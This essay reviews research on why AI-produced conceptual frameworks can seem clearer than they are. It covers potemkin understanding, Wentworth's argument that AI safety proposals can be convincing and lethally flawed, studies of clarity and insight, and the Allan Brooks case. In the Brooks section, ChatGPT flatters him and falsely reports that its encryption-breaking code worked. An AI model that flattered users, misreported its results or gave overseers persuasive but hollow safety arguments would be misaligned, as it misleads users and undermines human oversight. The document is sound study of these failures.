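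In a second experiment, Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, and Drucker and Mahowald also tracked which ideas appeared in its definitions. Definitions of "to forgive" nearly always included giving up resentment. But in definitions of "expert", the requirement to understand principles came and went about four times in each chain, which suggests that the model was not gradually working out what the concept requires. A higher share of its counterexamples were valid than in the mixed group (36% against 21% overall), but that share also fell, from 69% at the first attempt to between 17% and 30% in the second half of the chain.

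A 95-word definition with a clause for every objection looks more thorough than an 11-word one, so a grader who rewards thoroughness would presumably prefer it. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models themselves may treat length as a sign of quality. They did not test this, and their experiment does not show that training caused the behaviour.

There was also no comparison group of people playing by the same rules. Philosophers have improved their analyses of causation over decades, but we can't infer much from that about what a person would achieve in 50 quick rounds. Some of the concepts may also have no short, accurate definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. If he was right, a list may be the best that anyone can do for "game", though ideally a player would notice this and stop.

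### Defining a concept without being able to apply it

When a person defines a concept correctly, we usually infer that they can apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same inference works for language models. The paper named the failure to apply a correctly defined concept after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

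Their account starts with why exams work for people. Let X be everything someone might classify under a concept, such as all the poems that might be haiku and all the statements that might define one. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each item the person accepts and 0 to each item they reject, and f* is the correct interpretation. We can't test f on every item in X, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haiku with the same mistake.

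A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to test whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with the correct one, f*, on S must agree with it everywhere, and if no smaller part of S would do. For many concepts, asking for a definition is a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but differs from f* somewhere else. The questions in S are a valid test for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, and models' answers to those questions can't show whether they do.

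To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- Classify: decide whether something is an example of the concept. The material included recent competition poems and posts by people asking an internet forum whether they were overreacting.
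- Generate: produce an example that meets given constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- Edit: change something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The overall failure scores were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. Because random guessing would get half the classifications right, the researchers doubled the classification error rate, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples, and they failed 40% of the attempts at each of the other two tasks. Scores varied considerably between models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generating tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

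In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it answered no.

The researchers then checked whether models had a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2%.

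That result may overstate the progress, because o3-mini did worse on another test. Mancoridis and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write related questions, answer them, and mark its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers, so that it couldn't do well by marking everything correct. The marks were inconsistent with the answers about 31% of the time across all the models, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. The researchers regard this as a minimum, because the test doesn't detect a mistake when a model unintentionally gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct.

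One objection to the conclusion that models lack understanding is that stating a definition may be too weak a test even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. The researchers therefore also required models to classify some examples correctly before crediting them with a concept, but this predicted the models' later answers only slightly better. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers responded with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but scores for people on the same questions would be stronger evidence.

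A failure to apply a concept can also have a cause that has little to do with understanding it. A poet who is hard of hearing may know what a rhyme is and still choose a bad one. Language models process text in chunks that often don't correspond to sounds, so GPT-4o's trouble with the poem may reflect a poor grasp of pronunciation more than a poor grasp of ABAB. This explanation is less plausible for concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini shows that some of these rates can change quickly, so they should not be applied to current systems.

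The result still bears on frameworks, which consist largely of definitions. A grader can check a definition against a textbook in seconds, but checking whether a model can apply it to 20 awkward cases takes much longer. If a model defines fairness well but can't determine whether the park law is fair, its definition is no more evidence that it has dealt with the hard part than one copied from a book would be. Mancoridis and colleagues studied concepts whose correct application is mostly settled, whereas even the graders would disagree about how to apply "justice" or "consciousness".

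### Why plausible non-solutions may be easier to find

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that the problem is not specific to any one training method. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he imagines a company that asks an AI system how to keep a far more capable system safe. The AI produces a proposal that looks fine at first glance. The company can't build the more capable system to test the proposal without risking everyone's lives, so it has to rely on arguments. It asks the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it will work, and gets arguments that sound good to the researchers but contain subtle and lethal loopholes. Wentworth's explanation is that a search finds arguments that sound good to these researchers before it finds a solution, because such arguments are much easier to find.

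The reasoning can be made more precise. Suppose an AI generates proposals at random until the researchers accept one. They always accept a real solution, but they also accept some convincing non-solutions. If there are n convincing non-solutions for every solution, and the researchers catch a fraction c of them, the chance that the proposal they accept is a real solution is

1 / (1 + n(1 − c)).

| Convincing non-solutions per solution | Researchers catch none | They catch 90% | They catch 99% |
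| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | 77% | 97% |
| 30 | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |

More searching doesn't help, because it finds solutions and non-solutions in the same proportion. The first entry, 25%, is also the share of good answers that the undiscerning grader produced in the earlier example, because training on approval is a kind of search. If researchers can catch every non-solution, the chance is 100% however large n is.

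The argument therefore depends on n and c, and Wentworth doesn't estimate either. A large n seems plausible for conceptual questions. It is much easier to think of "treat like cases alike" than of an account that settles which cases are alike, and most of the frameworks discussed so far persuaded some very able people. But n depends on the AI as well as on the question. A system that understands a problem won't generate proposals at random, and it may offer real solutions more often than not.

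Critics of Wentworth's view argue that an AI that produces convincing nonsense about hard problems is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety proposals sound good but fail, we should expect its proposals for building more powerful AI to do the same. They also doubt that it matters how the AI fails. If it can't solve the problem, somebody may build the dangerous system anyway, whether the AI offers a false solution or admits that it doesn't know.

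The first part of this reply assumes that an AI is about equally good at everything. But researchers can test proposals for a faster or more capable system and discard the ones that fail. The same AI could therefore be useful for one kind of work and misleading in another, just as a student may do well in subjects with marked homework and badly in those without it. The second part may be right about a company that is determined to proceed, but not about people who would stop, or keep looking, if the AI told them it had no solution. For someone who wants to understand what justice is, "I don't know" is a much better answer than a framework that hides the difficulty.

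Another reply is that we would see evidence of real understanding in other fields. If AI systems were solving old puzzles in physics and biology, and making surprising predictions that experiments confirmed, they would plainly be capable of more than plausible nonsense, and it would be odd if they produced only nonsense when asked about safety or philosophy.

Such successes would show that the systems can find real solutions, and some of the same skills, such as noticing a hidden assumption in a proof, are useful in conceptual work. But they would not show that the systems use those skills when nobody can check the result. In physics, training and experiment both penalise an answer that merely looks right. On conceptual questions, graders have predictable biases, and an answer that suits those biases can score higher than a better one, so the same system may have learned different habits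 for the two kinds of work. Greenblatt's observations give some support to this, since he found the models at their worst on the tasks that were hardest to check. He nonetheless considered himself more optimistic than Wentworth that people in AI companies would notice the problem and be able to reduce it.

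## Why a feeling of clarity ends the search for errors

Readers could catch many of the gaps that graders miss, but only if they looked for them. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests why they often don't. He thinks people use the sense of clarity, the feeling of having understood something, to decide when they have thought enough, even though this feeling can occur without understanding.

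### Nguyen's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they have to stop thinking about most questions before they get to the bottom of them.
2. The sense of clarity is one of the signals they use. They keep working on what confuses them and move on from what feels clear.
3. The feeling can occur without understanding.
4. Anyone who doesn't care whether a set of ideas is accurate can shape it to produce the feeling.

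If all four are true, flawed ideas can feel so clear that people stop examining them before they find the flaws.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Nguyen has in mind everyday decisions, such as whom to vote for, where there is always more relevant evidence to consider. People can return to a question after they stop investigating it, but once it feels clear, they turn to more pressing questions and may never come back to it.

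The third premise follows from what the signal is for. We could be certain that we had understood something only by finishing the investigation that the signal is meant to spare us, so any signal quick enough to be useful has to be fallible. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) give an example in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. A rocket carrying nuclear waste needs much less of a push to leave the solar system than to hit the sun, but the sun's enormous mass and gravity make it seem that waste launched into space would easily fall in.

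The argument leaves out the Earth's motion. The Earth circles the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and so does anything we launch from it. A rocket has to cancel nearly all of that speed to fall into the sun. It needs about 42 kilometres per second to escape the solar system, so it has to add only 12. Both statements about the sun are true, and someone who finds the conclusion obvious has no reason to think about the Earth.

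As for the fourth premise, a person who designs ideas to persuade has two advantages over one who is trying to get things right. The ideas only have to hold up until people stop examining them, and the designer can drop any complication that makes them less persuasive. Nguyen compares this to restaurants that can concentrate on taste because they ignore health.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which has the least support. Nguyen calls this premise his "ruling supposition" and defends it by arguing that it would explain several things, including the appeal of conspiracy theories and of numerical rankings. He says this makes it a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing. He doesn't claim that clarity is the only signal people use, or that they can't learn to use others.

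### Sudden fit and later ease

Nguyen distinguishes two experiences that come with understanding. In a cognitive epiphany, pieces of information that didn't fit anywhere suddenly fit together. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the pleasure of this to an orgasm. Cognitive facility comes afterwards, when a person can quickly classify new cases, see how they connect, and explain them to other people. Real understanding usually brings both experiences, so people have some reason to rely on them.

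Someone who can't see why sincere people disagree about politics may come to believe a conspiracy theory in which a secret elite controls the other side. The disagreement then makes sense, and any news report that contradicts the theory is easy to explain, because that is what a corrupt press would publish. Mark Sargent, a film-maker who believes that the Earth is flat, told CNN that the belief made life and the universe "more manageable".

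"Treat like cases alike" can have the same effect, although it is a much better idea. A woman paid less than a man in the same job, a team penalized for a foul when the other side isn't, and a child given the smaller slice of cake all have the same complaint. A reader who sees this can classify new cases with hardly any effort, but mostly because they already know which similarities matter in these cases and use that knowledge without noticing. Defenders and critics of the park law in Hart's example would both find the precept just as easy to apply, but it wouldn't help them resolve their disagreement.

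### Clarity that nobody designed to mislead

Nguyen begins with manipulators because they are the easiest cases to recognise, but his argument doesn't depend on them. A superb pastry shop is a bad place for someone trying to eat healthily, even though the baker means no harm.

Nguyen's main example is a university where he once worked, which required departments to show in numbers how well they were educating their students. If a class did well on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking, the scores counted as evidence for several university-wide outcomes, including one for moral reflection. A database then passed the results to the department and the university, where they supported official values such as Community. When Nguyen entered his students' scores, he could see exactly how his class contributed to these outcomes and values, and he knew that administrators would understand the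 figures and act on them. To him, this felt just like understanding how well he taught. Nothing in the process gave anyone a reason to ask whether a multiple-choice test can measure moral reflection.

Administrators have good reasons to want such numbers, since they can't run a large institution on detailed descriptions of every class. But Nguyen, borrowing an idea from the philosopher A. W. Eaton, adds that a thing's effect can become part of its function without anybody intending it. If accountants invent a measure for their own purposes, and other institutions copy it because people find it so clear, then producing a feeling of clarity becomes part of the measure's function, as pumping blood is part of a heart's. Training on human approval could favour clear but incomplete frameworks in much the same way.

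Nguyen also puts less blame on the people who are taken in than some other philosophers do. Quassim Cassam, for example, explains a conspiracy theorist's beliefs by faults of character such as gullibility. Nguyen accepts that such faults make things worse. But if people with limited time have to rely on some quick signal, careful and intelligent readers are vulnerable too. This fits the history of von Neumann's proof better than an explanation based on carelessness does.

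### People overrate what they understand

The best-known evidence for a gap between understanding and the feeling of it comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
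3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Psychologists call this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it.

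When people rate how well they understand a device, they may be answering the easier question of whether they can use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the mechanism. Someone who has used a zipper every day for years knows how to operate one, and may give that knowledge a high rating when the question was about how the teeth lock together.

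*Broad effects of shallow understanding* casts some doubt on the usual explanation for the fall in ratings, which is that people who try to explain a zipper discover what they don't know about zippers. In three preregistered studies, people who tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. Explaining a zipper, for instance, lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in anyone's knowledge of snow, so the attempt may simply make people more modest. If so, the lower rating doesn't show that they have found any particular gap.

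Understanding a zipper is also very different from understanding a theory. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the same illusion about their own explanations. Shiffrin and colleagues go further and say that scientists usually overestimate their understanding. They think a plausible and satisfying explanation can discourage scientists from looking deeper, and that this is more likely when a model predicts well. Their view is close to Nguyen's supposition, but they support it mainly with examples and their own experience of how scientists work.

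Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that every scientific explanation is incomplete but doubts that this means scientists generally suffer from illusions. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional know that something is missing. Heck is right to distinguish incomplete explanations from illusions, and only an illusion would lead anyone to stop searching too soon.

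### Insight can make a claim feel true

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether a feeling of insight can make a claim more believable even when the feeling has nothing to do with the claim's truth. They showed 300 people statements, half of them false, each with one word scrambled. Participants tried to unscramble the word and then rated how true the statement was. They gave higher ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, even if the statements were false. The difference was largest when they reported an aha moment, at about 0.63 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

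A later paper, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, extended the test to beliefs that are hard to prove or disprove, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In an experiment with 3,000 people, participants again rated the statements as truer when they solved the anagram and had an aha moment. A second experiment, with 1,564 people, showed that the aha moment and the statement had to occur at the same time. The effect disappeared when people saw the statement ten seconds later, according to Warren (2022) in *Aha! moments give a “ring of truth” to completely unrelated statements*.

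The comparison between solved and unsolved anagrams has two weaknesses. Warren reports that people solved only about 60% of the anagrams in the 2020 experiment, and they may have rated the other statements low because they couldn't read one of the words. People who already knew a fact may also have found its missing word more easily. But prior knowledge can't explain why false statements seemed truer, and unreadable words can't explain why aha moments made a difference among the statements that people had unscrambled.

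Although the effect is brief, waiting for the feeling to pass is harder with a conceptual framework. The researchers had paired a statement with a separate anagram, whereas a framework itself produces the feeling of insight, and may do so again each time a reader uses it to explain something.

None of these experiments measured whether people stopped looking for errors. Participants rated a statement and went on to the next one. The results therefore show that insight affects belief, but Nguyen's stopping rule is still an inference. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) had proposed something very similar, that people use insight as a "fast and frugal substitute" for reviewing the evidence. They thought this was generally useful, because ideas that arrive with a feeling of insight are usually better than ideas that don't.

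### Sudden solutions are often right

*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the evidence for that view. People had 15 or 16 seconds to solve each puzzle. In one type, they had to find a word that combines with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" ("apple"). In another, they had to identify an object in a scrambled picture. After answering, they said whether the solution had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out. *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, an announcement by Otto from Drexel University, gives the results for word puzzles and pictures. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a later test of more than 400 people on three kinds of puzzle.

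| Puzzles | Sudden answers that were correct | Worked-out answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi, words | 94% | 78% |
| Salvi, pictures | 78% | 42% |
| Later study, compound words | 63% | 38% |
| Later study, TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| Later study, LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Sudden answers were correct more often in every row. Some of their advantage probably comes from the time limit. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight comes complete or not at all, so people who depend on insight tend to run out of time without answering, while people working through a puzzle can guess. In the word puzzles, 34% of the answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from people working the answer out.

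On the TriBond puzzles, sudden answers were twice as likely to be correct as worked-out ones, but most sudden answers were still wrong.

Puzzles like these are a favourable setting for insight. The solver can check in a second whether "apple" combines with all three words, and wrong words seldom feel right because nobody has chosen them to mislead. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues note in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* that false insights have been difficult to produce in the laboratory. They developed a method that produced them in two experiments with 300 people altogether, using words with related meanings to prepare participants for a false insight. People can therefore have a convincing aha moment about a wrong answer, but this happens less often when nobody has arranged the material to cause it.

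### Should anyone trust the feeling?

Philosophers have also disagreed about how reliable the sense of understanding is. Linda Zagzebski claimed in 2001 that we always know when we understand something. J. D. Trout argued the following year that the sense of understanding is a poor guide for scientists because cognitive biases can easily produce it. He advised them largely to ignore the feeling and to judge explanations by whether they make good predictions. In 2012 Stephen Grimm defended Trout's claim that the feeling and the understanding can occur without each other. Nguyen agrees with them on this, but he thinks Trout's advice suits communities that can work on a question for generations and is less useful to a person who has to decide something the same day.

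Trout's advice is also hard to apply to some conceptual questions. It works for Pearson's definition of causation, which led to a wrong prediction about the barometer, but it is much harder to say what "treat like cases alike" predicts. And an explanation can make correct predictions and still be wrong. Shiffrin and colleagues recall that in the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the correct answer, but his explanation for it was wrong and would have led to mistakes on slightly different versions of the problem.

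The feeling's reliability depends on which ideas a person meets, so the experiments on puzzles and on scrambled statements don't conflict. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach reached a similar conclusion about fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar, or merely printed in a legible font. According to Nguyen's summary, Reber and Unkelbach showed that this habit serves people well as long as they meet more true statements than false ones, and that it works better as the share of true statements grows.

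### How much clarity counts as evidence

Suppose a reader meets 100 conceptual frameworks, of which 5 are sound, and all 5 feel clear. Suppose 19 of the other 95 (20%) also feel clear. Then 5 of the 24 clear frameworks are sound, or 21%. Clarity is useful evidence in this case, because it raises the chance that a framework is sound from 5% to 21%.

Now suppose that some process selects frameworks for their appeal, so that 60% of the unsound ones feel clear. Then 57 unsound frameworks feel clear, and only 5 of the 62 clear frameworks, or 8%, are sound. The sound frameworks are as good as before and feel as clear, but the feeling of clarity has lost most of its value as evidence of soundness.

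In general, if s is the share of frameworks that are sound and f is the share of unsound ones that feel clear, the chance that a clear framework is sound is

s / (s + (1 − s) × f),

as long as every sound framework feels clear. The table shows the result for different values of s.

| Frameworks that are sound | Chance that a clear one is sound, if 20% of unsound ones feel clear | The same chance, if 60% do |
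| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 50% | 83% | 63% |
| 80% | 95% | 87% |

These figures are invented, but they show how Salvi and colleagues could find insight so reliable. Someone who solves most of the puzzles, and to whom few wrong answers feel right, is near the bottom left of the table. Someone reading about a question that most people who tried have failed to answer is in the top row, and towards the right if the answers come from a source that has learned to please.

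The assumption that every sound framework feels clear is optimistic, because a sound account of a hard question may have to admit what it leaves unresolved, and some readers will find that less satisfying than a neat account that doesn't. If only 3 of the 5 sound frameworks feel clear, and 57 of the unsound ones do, then 3 of the 60 clear frameworks are sound. That is 5%, no better than picking a framework at random. If fewer than 3 sound ones feel clear, clarity is evidence against a framework.

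Nguyen similarly thinks people should learn to distrust ideas that are a little too pleasant and effortless, as many have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. He also sees value in openly vague language, such as metaphors, because the difficulty of using it reminds people that they haven't finished thinking. Field had a similar reason for leaving "refers to" unexplained instead of hiding the gap with a list.

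This is good advice for deciding where to look harder, but it could be a bad rule for rejecting frameworks. In the original example, it would reject all 5 sound frameworks and keep only unsound ones. The reader has to examine the clear frameworks to find the sound ones, and selection for appeal adds to the work. Finding each sound framework takes about five examinations when there are 24 clear frameworks, and about twelve when there are 62.

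### Why the change is invisible from inside

When a reader finds a framework clear, the feeling is the same whether 19 or 57 unsound frameworks would have produced it, because the reader is looking at only one framework.

Someone who reads many frameworks might notice that 62 in 100 now feel clear, up from 24, but the obvious explanation is that the writers have improved. A reader who still assumes that 20% of unsound frameworks feel clear will infer that about 53 in every 100 frameworks are sound. The reader will then conclude that about 85% of the clear ones are sound, when the true figure is 8%, and so will trust clarity more after selection has made it less reliable.

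The stopping rule makes the mistake hard to correct. If readers investigate only what confuses them, they will investigate 76 frameworks before the selection and 38 after it. All of these are unsound in this example, so every investigation seems to confirm that confusion is a sign of a bad framework. Readers never find out how often clear frameworks are unsound, because they don't investigate them.

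In some fields, people discover their errors even after they stop looking for them. Nguyen's example is bridge-building, where engineers with a bad theory find out when their bridges fall down. The rocket to the sun would miss, however obvious the plan had seemed. Reber and Unkelbach found that people can change a rule of thumb when they get evidence that it has misled them, so a few such failures should make them more careful.

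Nguyen contrasts such fields with morality and aesthetics, where bad reasoning causes no obvious failure. The same is true of many conceptual questions. A head teacher who relies on a bad definition of causation may eventually see that the tutoring programme hasn't raised everyone's marks, but a legislator who relies on "treat like cases alike" will never get a comparable result. The closest thing to an obvious failure is an objection from the people the park law keeps out, and the law's defenders can dismiss that objection without departing from the precept.

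## What experiments and cases show about readers of AI text

Testing a research idea in computer science may take months, so specialists usually have to judge it from a written proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared such judgements with what happened when researchers carried the ideas out.

### Ideas that specialists overrated

In an earlier study, specialists in language processing had rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Other specialists wrote some of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. The raters didn't know which were which, and they gave the AI ideas higher scores. The follow-up had four steps:

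1. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic, such as mathematics or social bias, and received a random idea on it. The AI system had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19.
2. The researchers had three months to carry out their idea and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method.
3. They each submitted their code and a four-page paper.
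4. A group of 58 specialists reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell by 1.05 points for novelty and 1.88 for effectiveness, while scores for human ideas fell by only 0.01 and 0.05. The larger drop for AI ideas was statistically significant on all four measures.

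The human ideas also finished ahead on every measure, but this reversal is less certain than the drop in scores. Ideas vary so much in quality that 19 of them could easily score better than another 24 by luck. When Si and colleagues gave each idea a single average score, none of the differences after execution was significant. Most became significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but the four or five reviews of each paper largely reflect the same strengths and faults, so they are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The drop is more reliable because it compares each idea with itself. An idea that falls from 7 to 5 and one that falls from 4 to 2 have both lost two points, even though their scores are three points apart.

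Reviewers who saw only a proposal often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Later reviewers could see the results. For example, an AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

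Part of the drop came from changes the researchers made to save time and money. In six of the AI ideas, they replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation. For one of these, the plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement score. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

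They also stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to supply the details of the method. Someone discovered that these details were missing when they tried to use the proposal.

Scores before execution were mostly a poor guide to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, higher excitement scores from the first reviewers even tended to go with lower ones from the later reviewers. We might expect this if the system was good at writing proposals that appeal to reviewers, though 24 ideas are too few to establish it. The study also covered only prompting techniques, and it used a model from 2024, so newer systems may do better. But if specialists can overrate a proposal that someone will test within months, they could presumably also overrate an account of justice, which never gets a second review based on results.

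### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Most people who read AI text are not specialists in its subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well such readers can tell when a model is wrong (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). They showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from school and professional exams and trivia quizzes, so the researchers could check the answers.

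On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also only somewhat better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, participants' ratings were higher for the correct one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

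In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, which the researchers' analysis treats as moderate evidence of no real difference.

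A reader may likewise trust a 95-word definition more than an 11-word one without judging it any better, although Steyvers and colleagues did not test definitions. They also used models that are now old, and participants who mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

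Participants were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

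This remedy is harder to apply to conceptual frameworks. Researchers can check whether a model's exam answers are right 70% of the time when it assigns them a probability of 0.7, but they have no marked answers about justice to check against. A framework may also leave out the hard part of a problem even if the model is right to be confident in every sentence.

### Felt and tested understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI tools may come to think they understand more than they do. They presented this as a hypothesis and did not report an experiment. To test it, researchers would need to measure both how much people think they understand and how much they actually do. Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in a model's answer, which is different from confidence in their own understanding.

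*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as growing vegetables, either from an AI summary or by searching the web. Those who used AI tended to develop shallower knowledge, even when the core facts in the results were the same. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who search the web have to find the sources and put the information together themselves. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad writes that asking a question, getting a polished synthesis and moving on "feels like effortless learning".

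After learning about a topic, participants wrote advice, which served as one measure of how deeply they had learned. infoDOCKET (2025), a library news site, reports that 1,501 people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

But the AI users seem to have noticed that they were learning less, since they felt they had learned less than the web searchers felt they had (Çelebi 2025, *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources*). This is evidence against the simplest version of Messeri and Crockett's hypothesis, in which AI makes people feel they understand more while they understand less. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the AI users could still have overestimated what they knew, and they weren't scientists using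 AI in their own research.

By contrast, *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on AI and student writing, describes an experiment in which undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than a control group that used traditional methods. A student who feels absorbed in a subject could easily mistake that feeling for a sign of learning.

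Other studies have found learning gains. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines the results of randomised trials. In 12 of them, with 955 students, those who used a language model as a personalised learning aid scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that the predicted effect in a new setting ranges from a large loss to a very large gain, and the paper rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy*, a paper about good habits for using language models, summarises four other large analyses from 2025. They tended to find moderate to large gains in achievement, and moderate gains in reasoning and in learners' autonomy. In one of them, the effects on autonomy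 were smaller and more fragile than those on knowledge and skills.

These gains don't conflict with Melumad and Yun's results, because using an AI tutor throughout a course is very different from reading one summary about vegetables. The trials also tested how well students had learned material their teachers already understood. If a definition in the course left out something important and the exam didn't test for it, a student could learn the definition and still get full marks.

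### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, believed for three weeks in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had founded a new kind of mathematics. He later gave the New York Times the full conversation, which contained 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. The newspaper's report (republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*) and Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) describe how the belief grew and what ended it.

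On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considered this the point at which ChatGPT's replies went from straightforward and mostly accurate to flattering. Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT told him the idea was revolutionary.

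According to Futurism, before the theory had any principles, Brooks and ChatGPT chose the name "chronoarithmics" for it, partly because it hinted at numbers interacting with time. ChatGPT then asked whether Brooks was ready to start framing the core principles. It later described numbers that could "emerge" over time, and suggested uses in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, found that it blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. A reader who knows only the looser meanings will find such a theory easy to follow and won't see that the mathematics is missing.

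Brooks wanted proof, and ChatGPT began by writing real programs to break encryption. When these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks had left high school early and had no training in programming, so he could not tell that the reports were false. Tao said that chatbots' replies add to this problem because they are long and polished and often come as numbered lists that look rigorous.

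The supposed success alarmed Brooks, because banks and governments depend on encryption. He warned security agencies in Canada and the United States at ChatGPT's urging, and almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious. The theory now had an explanation for its own lack of support, like the conspiracy theories Nguyen discusses.

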